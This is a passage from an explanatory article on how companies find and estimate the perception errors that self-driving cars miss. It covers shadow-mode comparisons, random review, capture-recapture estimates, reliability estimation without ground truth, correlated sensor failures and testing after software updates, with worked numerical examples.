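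The software would probably still miss the ghost car, because its size is normal for a car and its speed is normal for a parked one. The software would need another feature, such as the behaviour of the surrounding traffic, which Jin and colleagues use to tell ghosts from real vehicles. Even that would help little if the next lane stayed empty for those 2 seconds.

The missed pedestrian has no track during the gap in detection, so the software has nothing to score. It could rank her only if a second detector had reported her during that gap.

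### Running a new model silently

In what engineers often call shadow mode, the car drives with its current software while a second version receives the same sensor data and produces its own object list or planned path. The second version has no effect on the steering or brakes. The car saves the moments when the two versions differ by more than a set amount, and the company reviews them later.

The main advantage of a silent model is that it can check more of the driving. Relabelling needs a recording, and the car has overwritten most of its recordings by the end of the day. A silent model checks the data before then, so a disagreement can trigger the car to save the recording. But the model has to run on the car's own computer, in real time and without later frames, so it is usually a much weaker check than a large model run on the recording overnight.

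Suppose the active version misses 20 relevant objects per 1,000 kilometres. The new version detects 12 of these, but misses 5 that the active version detects. The comparison then flags 17 differences, and someone has to look at the recordings to tell which version was wrong in each case. It doesn't flag the other 8 objects, which both versions missed. The number of differences would also fall as the two versions became more alike, even if neither had improved.

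The new version may detect the pedestrian by the van if its training included more people partly hidden by parked vehicles. If the engineers changed only how the software handles traffic lights, it will almost certainly miss her too. A version trained on the same images, with the same few examples of glare on wet roads, will probably also report the ghost car.

Comparing the software's plans with a human driver's actions, while the software runs without controlling the car, partly solves this problem. If the software plans to brake hard for a car and the driver goes straight through the place where the software detected it, the car was almost certainly not there. But this catches only false detections in the driver's path, and the one in this example was in the next lane. The comparison also doesn't reveal a missed pedestrian who stays on the kerb, because the driver has no reason to act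 differently from the software.

The figures for ObjectLab and the simple confidence ranking are a rough guide to what such comparisons might achieve, but neither method ran in a moving car. Shadow mode's precision would also change with every release, because it depends on how much the two versions differ.

### Reviewing randomly chosen driving

In a random review, people compare clips chosen at random from all the company's driving with the car's object list. The other methods select clips in which a program has found something odd. Random selection is especially useful for estimating how many errors remain unseen, because an error with no outward sign is as likely to be selected as one that made the car swerve.

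It is also slow. If a car makes 20 relevant errors per 1,000 kilometres and averages 30 km/h, an hour of driving contains 0.6 errors on average. Reviewers would have to check about 167 hours of driving to find 100 errors, and checking every object in every frame takes far longer than watching the video. Most clips would probably show ordinary driving in good weather. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) lists too much daylight and clear weather among the common faults of perception datasets. Drawing separate samples for night, rain and low sun would help, if the company weights them when it calculates an overall rate.

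Reviewers also make errors, and Penquitt and colleagues found that annotators tend to accept a category suggested on the screen. In photos of kitchen objects, a suggestion raised the average probability they gave that category by 16.8 percentage points. The effect was 6.1 points for Cityscapes and absent for KITTI, so it seems to be weaker for traffic, where objects such as buses are usually obvious. A reviewer who sees the car's labels from the start may still accept a wrong one too readily, such as "post" for a child at the kerb.

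The two errors call for different displays. A reviewer would spot the ghost car at once if the video showed the self-driving car's boxes, since one of them would surround a patch of wet road, but would have nothing to notice without them. The boxes make the missed pedestrian harder to spot, because they draw attention to the objects that the car found. The sensible solution is to have reviewers mark what they see in the plain recording first and show them the boxes afterwards.

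Reviewers may still miss a woman who is mostly behind a van for 1.5 seconds, as the auditors missed the motorcycle. A second reviewer helps, but costs as much as the first. In the expert check of KITTI and Cityscapes, each of the three experts looked at different images, so no expert's work was checked by another. A cheaper test is to mix some clips with known errors into the random ones and count how many of those errors the reviewers find.

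The company also has to act on the results. The 2025 study of annotation problems describes labelling without a feedback loop, where nobody systematically reviews the labels and the same errors persist from one round to the next. If reviewers keep correcting the labels for people behind vans, but the company still instructs labellers to ignore those people, the next model will learn to ignore them again.

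### What all five methods miss

If the van hides the pedestrian completely and she walks away behind it, none of the five methods will reveal that the car missed her. No laser pulse reaches her, and she doesn't appear in any camera image. The larger model can't find her in a later frame, the two sensors don't disagree, and no track flickers. The silent model receives the same data, and a human reviewer sees only the van. Some testers would excuse the car for not reporting her, but the methods would also miss her if she were about to step into the road.

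Fan and colleagues' system can keep tracking an object when no lidar points fall on it, but it deletes the boxes for those moments before scoring because human labellers don't draw empty boxes. This convention can hide a missed person even when the software has estimated her position. A company looking for missed objects could keep the boxes, though it would be relying on a guess about how each object moved while out of sight.

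Every method can miss an object that is visible in the sensor data. A distant person in dark clothing may return three or four laser pulses and appear as a smudge in the camera image. If labellers leave such people out, the car's detector learns to leave them out too, as do the larger model and the silent model. Ma and colleagues noticed that their automatic labels contained fewer pedestrians than the human labels, particularly far away. Adding another model trained on the same labels would increase agreement between the models, but it wouldn't make them much more likely to detect these people.

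Human labelling can have the same weakness. In Penquitt and colleagues' procedure, people draw boxes and vote on categories only for objects that an annotator marked in the opening rounds. Eleven votes make an object's category more reliable, but they don't recover objects that every annotator missed in those rounds.

The car and the larger model can also make the same false detection. Qi and colleagues show failures in which their larger model mistakes something with a similar shape for a vehicle. If the car made the same mistake, the corrected list would contain the same vehicle, and the comparison would count the error as a correct detection.

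Finding errors that no human saw requires information that the car didn't have, such as a recording from a roadside camera, another car or a drone. *Drones as Annotators* uses drone views to label objects in a ground vehicle's lidar data. Adding these views to LISO, an existing automatic labelling method, raised its average precision from 30% to 83%, where a box counted as correct if it overlapped the reference box by at least half when seen from above. According to the paper, hand-drawn labels are still better than its automatic ones.

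A drone above the street could have filmed the pedestrian behind the van and shown that the next lane was empty. But it could not film her under a tree or a bridge, and no company is going to fly one above every car. For now, views from outside the car are practical mainly at a few chosen junctions, where they can show how often the car's own recordings miss someone.

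## Estimating how many errors remain unseen

A company that uses all of these methods will still find only some of its cars' errors, so it has to estimate how many it missed. Random sampling works well for common errors, but rare ones require impractically large samples, and the methods that need less data rely on assumptions that are hard to check.

### From a random sample to a rate

Suppose a fleet drives 1,000,000 kilometres in a month. Reviewers fully check 5,000 randomly chosen kilometres and find 100 relevant errors, which is 20 per 1,000 kilometres, or about 20,000 for the whole month. Another random sample would contain slightly more or fewer errors, so the estimate needs an interval. The 95% interval for a count of 100 is about 81 to 122, or roughly 16,000 to 24,000 errors for the month.

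This interval assumes that errors occur independently. If 40 of the 100 errors came from one wet junction on one evening, the sample contains much less information about the rest of the fleet's driving. Treating each trip as a single unit and calculating how much the error rate varies between trips gives a wider, more realistic interval.

Reviewers also miss some errors, so the rate based on their counts needs correcting. If that rate is 20 errors per 1,000 kilometres and reviewers find 80% of the known errors mixed into their clips, the corrected rate is 20 ÷ 0.8 = 25 per 1,000 kilometres. This correction is probably too small, because the known errors are likely to be easier to spot than the others, given that someone has already spotted them.

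A company can combine the random sample with clips saved by a trigger such as hard braking, though those clips can't replace the sample. Suppose a test car drives 100,000 stretches of ten seconds, and its triggers save 1,000 of them. Reviewers check all 1,000 and find an error in 300. They also check a random 2,000 of the other 99,000 stretches and find an error in 4, which suggests about 198 errors in that group and about 500 in total. Using the triggered clips alone would give either 300, by counting only their errors, or 30,000, by applying their 30% error rate to all the driving.

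Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 4 errors in the random sample. The 95% interval for that count is 1.1 to 10.2, so the total could be between about 350 and 810. The company could narrow this range by checking more random stretches, but only if the car saved them before its buffer overwrote them.

### When reviewers find nothing

A sample without any errors doesn't show that the rate is zero. If each of n independent units has a probability p of containing an error, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

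(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

Showing that a car makes fewer than one error per 100,000 kilometres takes about 300,000 error-free kilometres. If reviewers find one error, the requirement rises to about 474,000 kilometres, and if they find two, it rises to about 630,000. If they notice only 80% of errors, they need 375,000 kilometres even if they find none.

A car that only just meets the target will almost certainly fail this test. Even a car that averages one error every 300,000 kilometres, a third of the permitted error rate, has only a 37% chance of completing the distance without an error.

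Waymo's large fleet covers 300,000 kilometres in about eight hours, but checking that much driving for errors is much harder. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) assumes at best one labelled frame every 10 metres and five minutes of work per frame. Labelling 300,000 kilometres would then mean 30 million frames and 2.5 million hours of work, and would cost about €23 million at Germany's 2019 minimum wage. Software can label far more cheaply, but then the bound covers only errors that the software can recognise.

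Gottschalk and colleagues considered a much harder target, proving directly that a car's perception is safe enough for it to cause fewer deaths than human drivers. In their best case, this would take 1.5 trillion labelled frames and cost €1.16 trillion, about a third of Germany's gross domestic product in 2019. Several of their inputs are guesses, including that people will want automated cars to be at least ten times safer than human drivers. But even if the estimate were 100 times too high, no company would pay for that much labelling.

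### Comparing two searches of the same driving

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method, capture-recapture, can estimate how many perception errors two searches have both failed to find. If one search finds n₁ errors, the other finds n₂, and m errors are in both lists, the estimated total is

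N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Suppose two detectors search the same recordings for pedestrians that the car missed. Detector A finds 120 misses and detector B finds 90, with 60 in common. B found half of the misses that A found, so if it also found half of the rest, the total is 2 × 90 = 180. Together the detectors found 120 + 90 − 60 = 150, which leaves 30 unseen. An approximate 95% interval for the total is 161 to 198, so the number unseen is probably between 11 and 48.

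If there are 40 more pedestrians whom neither detector can find, perhaps because a van hid them, the three counts and the estimate stay the same, although the true total is now 220 and the number unseen is 70. The interval doesn't widen either, and its upper end is well below the true value.

Less extreme differences in how easy errors are to find also distort the estimate. Suppose a set of recordings contains 100 easy misses and 100 hard ones, and each detector has an 80% chance of finding any easy miss and a 20% chance of finding any hard one. On average, each detector finds 100 misses, 68 of which both find, and the formula gives a total of 147 instead of the true 200.

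| Situation | A finds | B finds | Both find | Estimate | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectors work independently | 120 | 90 | 60 | 180 | 180 |
| 40 more misses that neither can find | 120 | 90 | 60 | 180 | 220 |
| Half the misses easy, half hard | 100 | 100 | 68 | 147 | 200 |
| 10 of the 60 common finds not recognised as the same | 120 | 90 | 50 | 216 | 180 |

In theory, separating the easy misses from the hard ones corrects the estimate in the third case. The detectors share 64 easy finds and 4 hard ones, and the formula gives 100 for each group. In practice, nobody knows in advance which misses are hard, though distance and the number of lidar points are reasonable guides. An overlap of 4 is also so small that one more shared find would lower the estimate for the hard group from 100 to 80.

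The last case in the table comes from the rule for deciding when two finds are the same error. If the rule is too strict, the overlap shrinks and the estimate rises. The overlap also shrinks when detectors have opposite weaknesses. A camera-based search that fails in the dark and a lidar-based search that fails in rain will share few finds, so the formula will overestimate the total.

Estimates of perception errors are more likely to be too low than too high, because the two detectors tend to miss the same people, especially if they were trained on the same labels. Comparing the errors found in the car's recordings with those found by a roadside camera would avoid much of this problem, but only at junctions that have a camera.

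### Reliability without a reference truth

Capture-recapture needs two lists of confirmed errors. In *Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information*, Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2019) asked whether a company could learn how reliable its sensors are without confirming errors, just by comparing the sensors' outputs. If so, ordinary cars with human drivers and standard sensors could supply the data.

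*Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2018), a German conference paper from the Technical University of Munich and Audi, summarises the model. The model applies to a limited area around the car that several sensors cover. At each moment the area either contains an object or is empty, and nobody knows which. Each sensor has a probability of reporting an object when one is there and a smaller probability of reporting one when the area is empty. The software estimates the probabilities that best explain how often each combination of sensor reports occurs.

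The table below is calculated from known probabilities to show why the combinations are informative. In this example, an object is present 20% of the time. Each of three sensors detects a present object 95% of the time and reports a ghost in an empty area 1% of the time. The sensors make their errors independently.

| Sensor reports | Moments with an object, per million | Empty moments, per million | Most likely explanation |
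|---|---|---|---|
| A and B report an object, C does not | 9,025 | 79 | C missed a real object (99%) |
| Only A reports an object | 475 | 7,841 | A reported a ghost (94%) |
| No sensor reports an object | 25 | 776,239 | The area is empty |

The last row shows the 25 moments per million in which all three sensors miss the object. Comparing the sensors can't reveal these moments, but the model can estimate how many there are from how often each sensor misses objects that the others detect.

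The number of sensors limits what the software can estimate. Two sensors produce four combinations, whose frequencies give three independent numbers. That is too few to determine five unknowns (how often an object is present, plus two probabilities for each sensor). Three sensors give seven numbers for seven unknowns, which is just enough if errors are independent but leaves no data to check that assumption. Five sensors give 31 numbers for 11 unknowns, so the software can also estimate some forms of dependence.

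Berk and colleagues showed on synthetic data that the method recovers the correct reliabilities if the statistical model adequately describes the errors and their dependence. They say the main challenge is checking the model's adequacy without a reference truth. A follow-up, *Exploiting Redundancy for Reliability Analysis of Sensor Perception in Automated Driving Vehicles* (2020), also tested its method on simulated data.

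Tests on real data have been less convincing. *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities Without Ground Truth* (Kryda, Berk and colleagues, 2021) compared the estimates for an area covered by five sensors with reference values from high-resolution lidar and human labels. The estimates had the same order of magnitude as the reference values but did not match them exactly. Such estimates may be accurate enough to identify a very bad sensor, but not to tell whether an update has cut misses by 30%.

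Kryda, Qiu and colleagues then tried the approach on Waymo's public dataset in *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth* (2023). Some of their estimates were close, but the results were not robust to different parameter settings. This is a serious weakness because a company without a reference truth wouldn't know which settings gave the close estimates.

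### An application to production cars

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Silence Is Not Assurance*, applied a related model to 39,800 seconds of driving in 13 car models from Toyota (including Lexus), Hyundai and Honda. They wanted to know how often the lane-keeping display shows the driver that the system has lost the lane markings. Their model inferred whether the markings were hard to perceive in a given second from three signals: the car's own display, the confidence of a separate windscreen camera system, and hard steering by the driver.

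The model estimated that the markings were hard to perceive in 13% of seconds, and that the display showed them as undetected in only 47% of those seconds (95% interval 34% to 62%). This share was 79% for Honda and about 45% for the other two. Drivers steered hard after only 29% of the difficult seconds, mostly because the road required it, so their steering would have been a poor indicator of lost markings.

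These are failures by driver-assistance cars to report a perception problem. The recordings came from a collection of difficult driving, so the 13% is not a rate for ordinary roads. The model also depends heavily on the separate camera, whose confidence was almost never low in seconds that the model classed as easy. Counting the camera's low-confidence seconds without the model gives nearly the same answer, because the display reported undetected markings in 45% of them. The model therefore adds little to a direct comparison with another camera, and that camera can also be wrong.

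With only three signals, Yang and colleagues couldn't measure whether the display and the camera tended to fail together. They repeated the calculation with the correlation fixed at 25%, 50% and 100% of its largest possible value, and the result changed from 47% to 42%, 39% and 45%, respectively. Their conclusion that the display misses about half of the difficult seconds still holds. A robotaxi company could likewise publish an estimate of its unseen errors for each plausible level of dependence.

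### What happens when sensors fail together

For two sensors that each miss an object with probability p, Gottschalk and colleagues give the approximate chance that both miss it as

joint misses ≈ ρp + p²

where ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for errors that always coincide. If each sensor misses 1 object in 1,000, even a small correlation makes a large difference.

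| Correlation | Objects that both sensors miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | about 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.1 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.6 | about 1 in 1,700 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 |

A correlation of 0.1 between two sensors' misses means that when one sensor misses an object, the other has about a 10% chance of missing it too, rather than 0.1%. Such correlation also affects estimates made without a reference truth. In the three-sensor example above, a correlation of 0.1 would raise the number of moments in which all three sensors miss an object from 25 per million to about 320, according to the dependence formula in Berk and colleagues' 2018 paper.

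Gottschalk and colleagues measured much higher correlations between pairs of neural networks that classified handwritten letters or small photographs. When both networks were trained on the same images, the correlation was 0.71 for letters and about 0.74 for photographs. Training them on separate images reduced it to about 0.58 and 0.65, while changing one network's architecture made almost no difference. The correlation was close to 1 for the images the networks were most confident about, so comparing their answers would rarely have revealed errors on them.

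These were small networks on toy problems, with error rates from about 9% to 34%, and both networks in a pair received the same image. The researchers say that their findings do not apply directly to cameras, lidar and radar, which differ physically. Different sensors probably share fewer errors, but that has to be measured. Showing that the correlation is low enough for joint misses to be about 1 in a million takes roughly 3 million labelled moments, about as many as testing the two sensors together directly.

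This weakens one of the more hopeful proposals for testing. Berk and colleagues (2018) consider a car that passes an object to the planner only if at least two of three sensors confirm it. Their example target is one error per billion hours, which would take about 2 billion hours of testing to demonstrate directly. If the sensors' errors are independent, the car can meet this target even if each sensor makes an error about every 670 hours, and testing on the order of 1,000 hours could demonstrate that sensor error rate.

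They expect only weak dependence between radar, cameras and lidar, and argue that the sensor requirement would still be much easier to meet. By their formula, each sensor could make about 34 errors per billion hours if the correlation were 0.01, but only about 4 if it were 0.1. Testing for that lower rate would again take hundreds of millions of hours.

### Rare conditions

Sensors can have correlated errors just because they face the same bad weather. Suppose two sensors each miss 1 object in 1,000 in clear air and 1 in 10 in dense fog, and their errors are independent within each condition. If 1% of objects appear in fog, both sensors miss about 1 object in 10,000 overall, and 99% of these shared misses happen in fog. Someone who tested the sensors only in clear air would correctly find their errors independent there, but wrongly conclude that both sensors miss only 1 object in a million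 overall.

A random sample of driving contains little of the rare conditions in which errors are most frequent. Suppose a car makes one serious error per 100,000 kilometres in ordinary conditions and one per 500 kilometres when low sun reflects off a wet road. If 1% of its distance is in such glare, then over a million kilometres it makes about 20 serious errors in glare and 10 elsewhere. A random sample of 5,000 kilometres includes only about 50 kilometres of glare, and there is about a 90% chance that it contains none of the glare errors.

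The 3/n bound has the same weakness. If a car drives 300,000 kilometres without an error, the bound puts its overall error rate below one per 100,000 kilometres. But if only 3,000 of those kilometres were in glare, the bound for glare is at best one error per 1,000 kilometres.

Sampling each condition separately is much more efficient. If reviewers review 3,000 of their 5,000 kilometres in glare, they should find about 6 glare errors. They can then multiply the error rate in each condition by the distance the fleet drives in it and add the results. The company must also know that distance, because any error in it makes the estimate for that condition wrong by the same proportion. If the company assumes that glare occurs on 1% of the distance but it actually occurs on 2%, the estimate of glare errors is half what it should be.

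Gottschalk and colleagues advise against skipping harmless-looking scenes to save time unless there is evidence that the scenes are harmless. They point out that fatal crashes involving driver assistance have happened in situations that a person would not have considered critical. Sampling conditions separately works only for conditions that someone has thought of. A small random sample of everything else can reveal a new condition, though probably only after it has caused several errors.

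### After a software update

An estimate applies only to the software version that produced the errors. A new detector can remove old errors and introduce others, so 300,000 error-free kilometres with the previous version don't show that the new one meets the target. Strictly speaking, the count of error-free kilometres restarts at zero whenever a release changes the detector. Berk and colleagues' 2018 paper lists how to account for system changes mathematically among the unsolved problems.

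A company can avoid some of the cost by running the new version on recordings that people have already labelled, but those recordings must be a random sample. Suppose the old and new versions each miss 100 pedestrians in the same month of driving, 60 of them the same people. If engineers test the new version only on the old version's 100 misses, it misses 60 and appears 40% better, because the test leaves out the 40 pedestrians whom only the new version misses. Engineers who keep adjusting the software to the same recordings will also overestimate its performance on new ones, so the company has to set some recordings aside for testing only.

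If a large random replay shows that the new version makes at most twice as many errors as the old one, the company could reasonably claim fewer than one error per 50,000 kilometres, instead of its earlier claim of fewer than one per 100,000. But a replay of 10,000 kilometres would probably contain no errors this rare from either version. The company would then have to compare more common, less serious errors and assume that the rare ones had changed in the same way.

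The methods for finding errors also change over time. Suppose a company's cars miss pedestrians 200 times in one month and 160 times in the next, while a better search raises the share of misses that the company finds from 50% to 75%. The number found then rises from 100 to 120, even though the true number fell. Running the new search on the first month's recordings would make the two counts comparable, if the company has kept those recordings.
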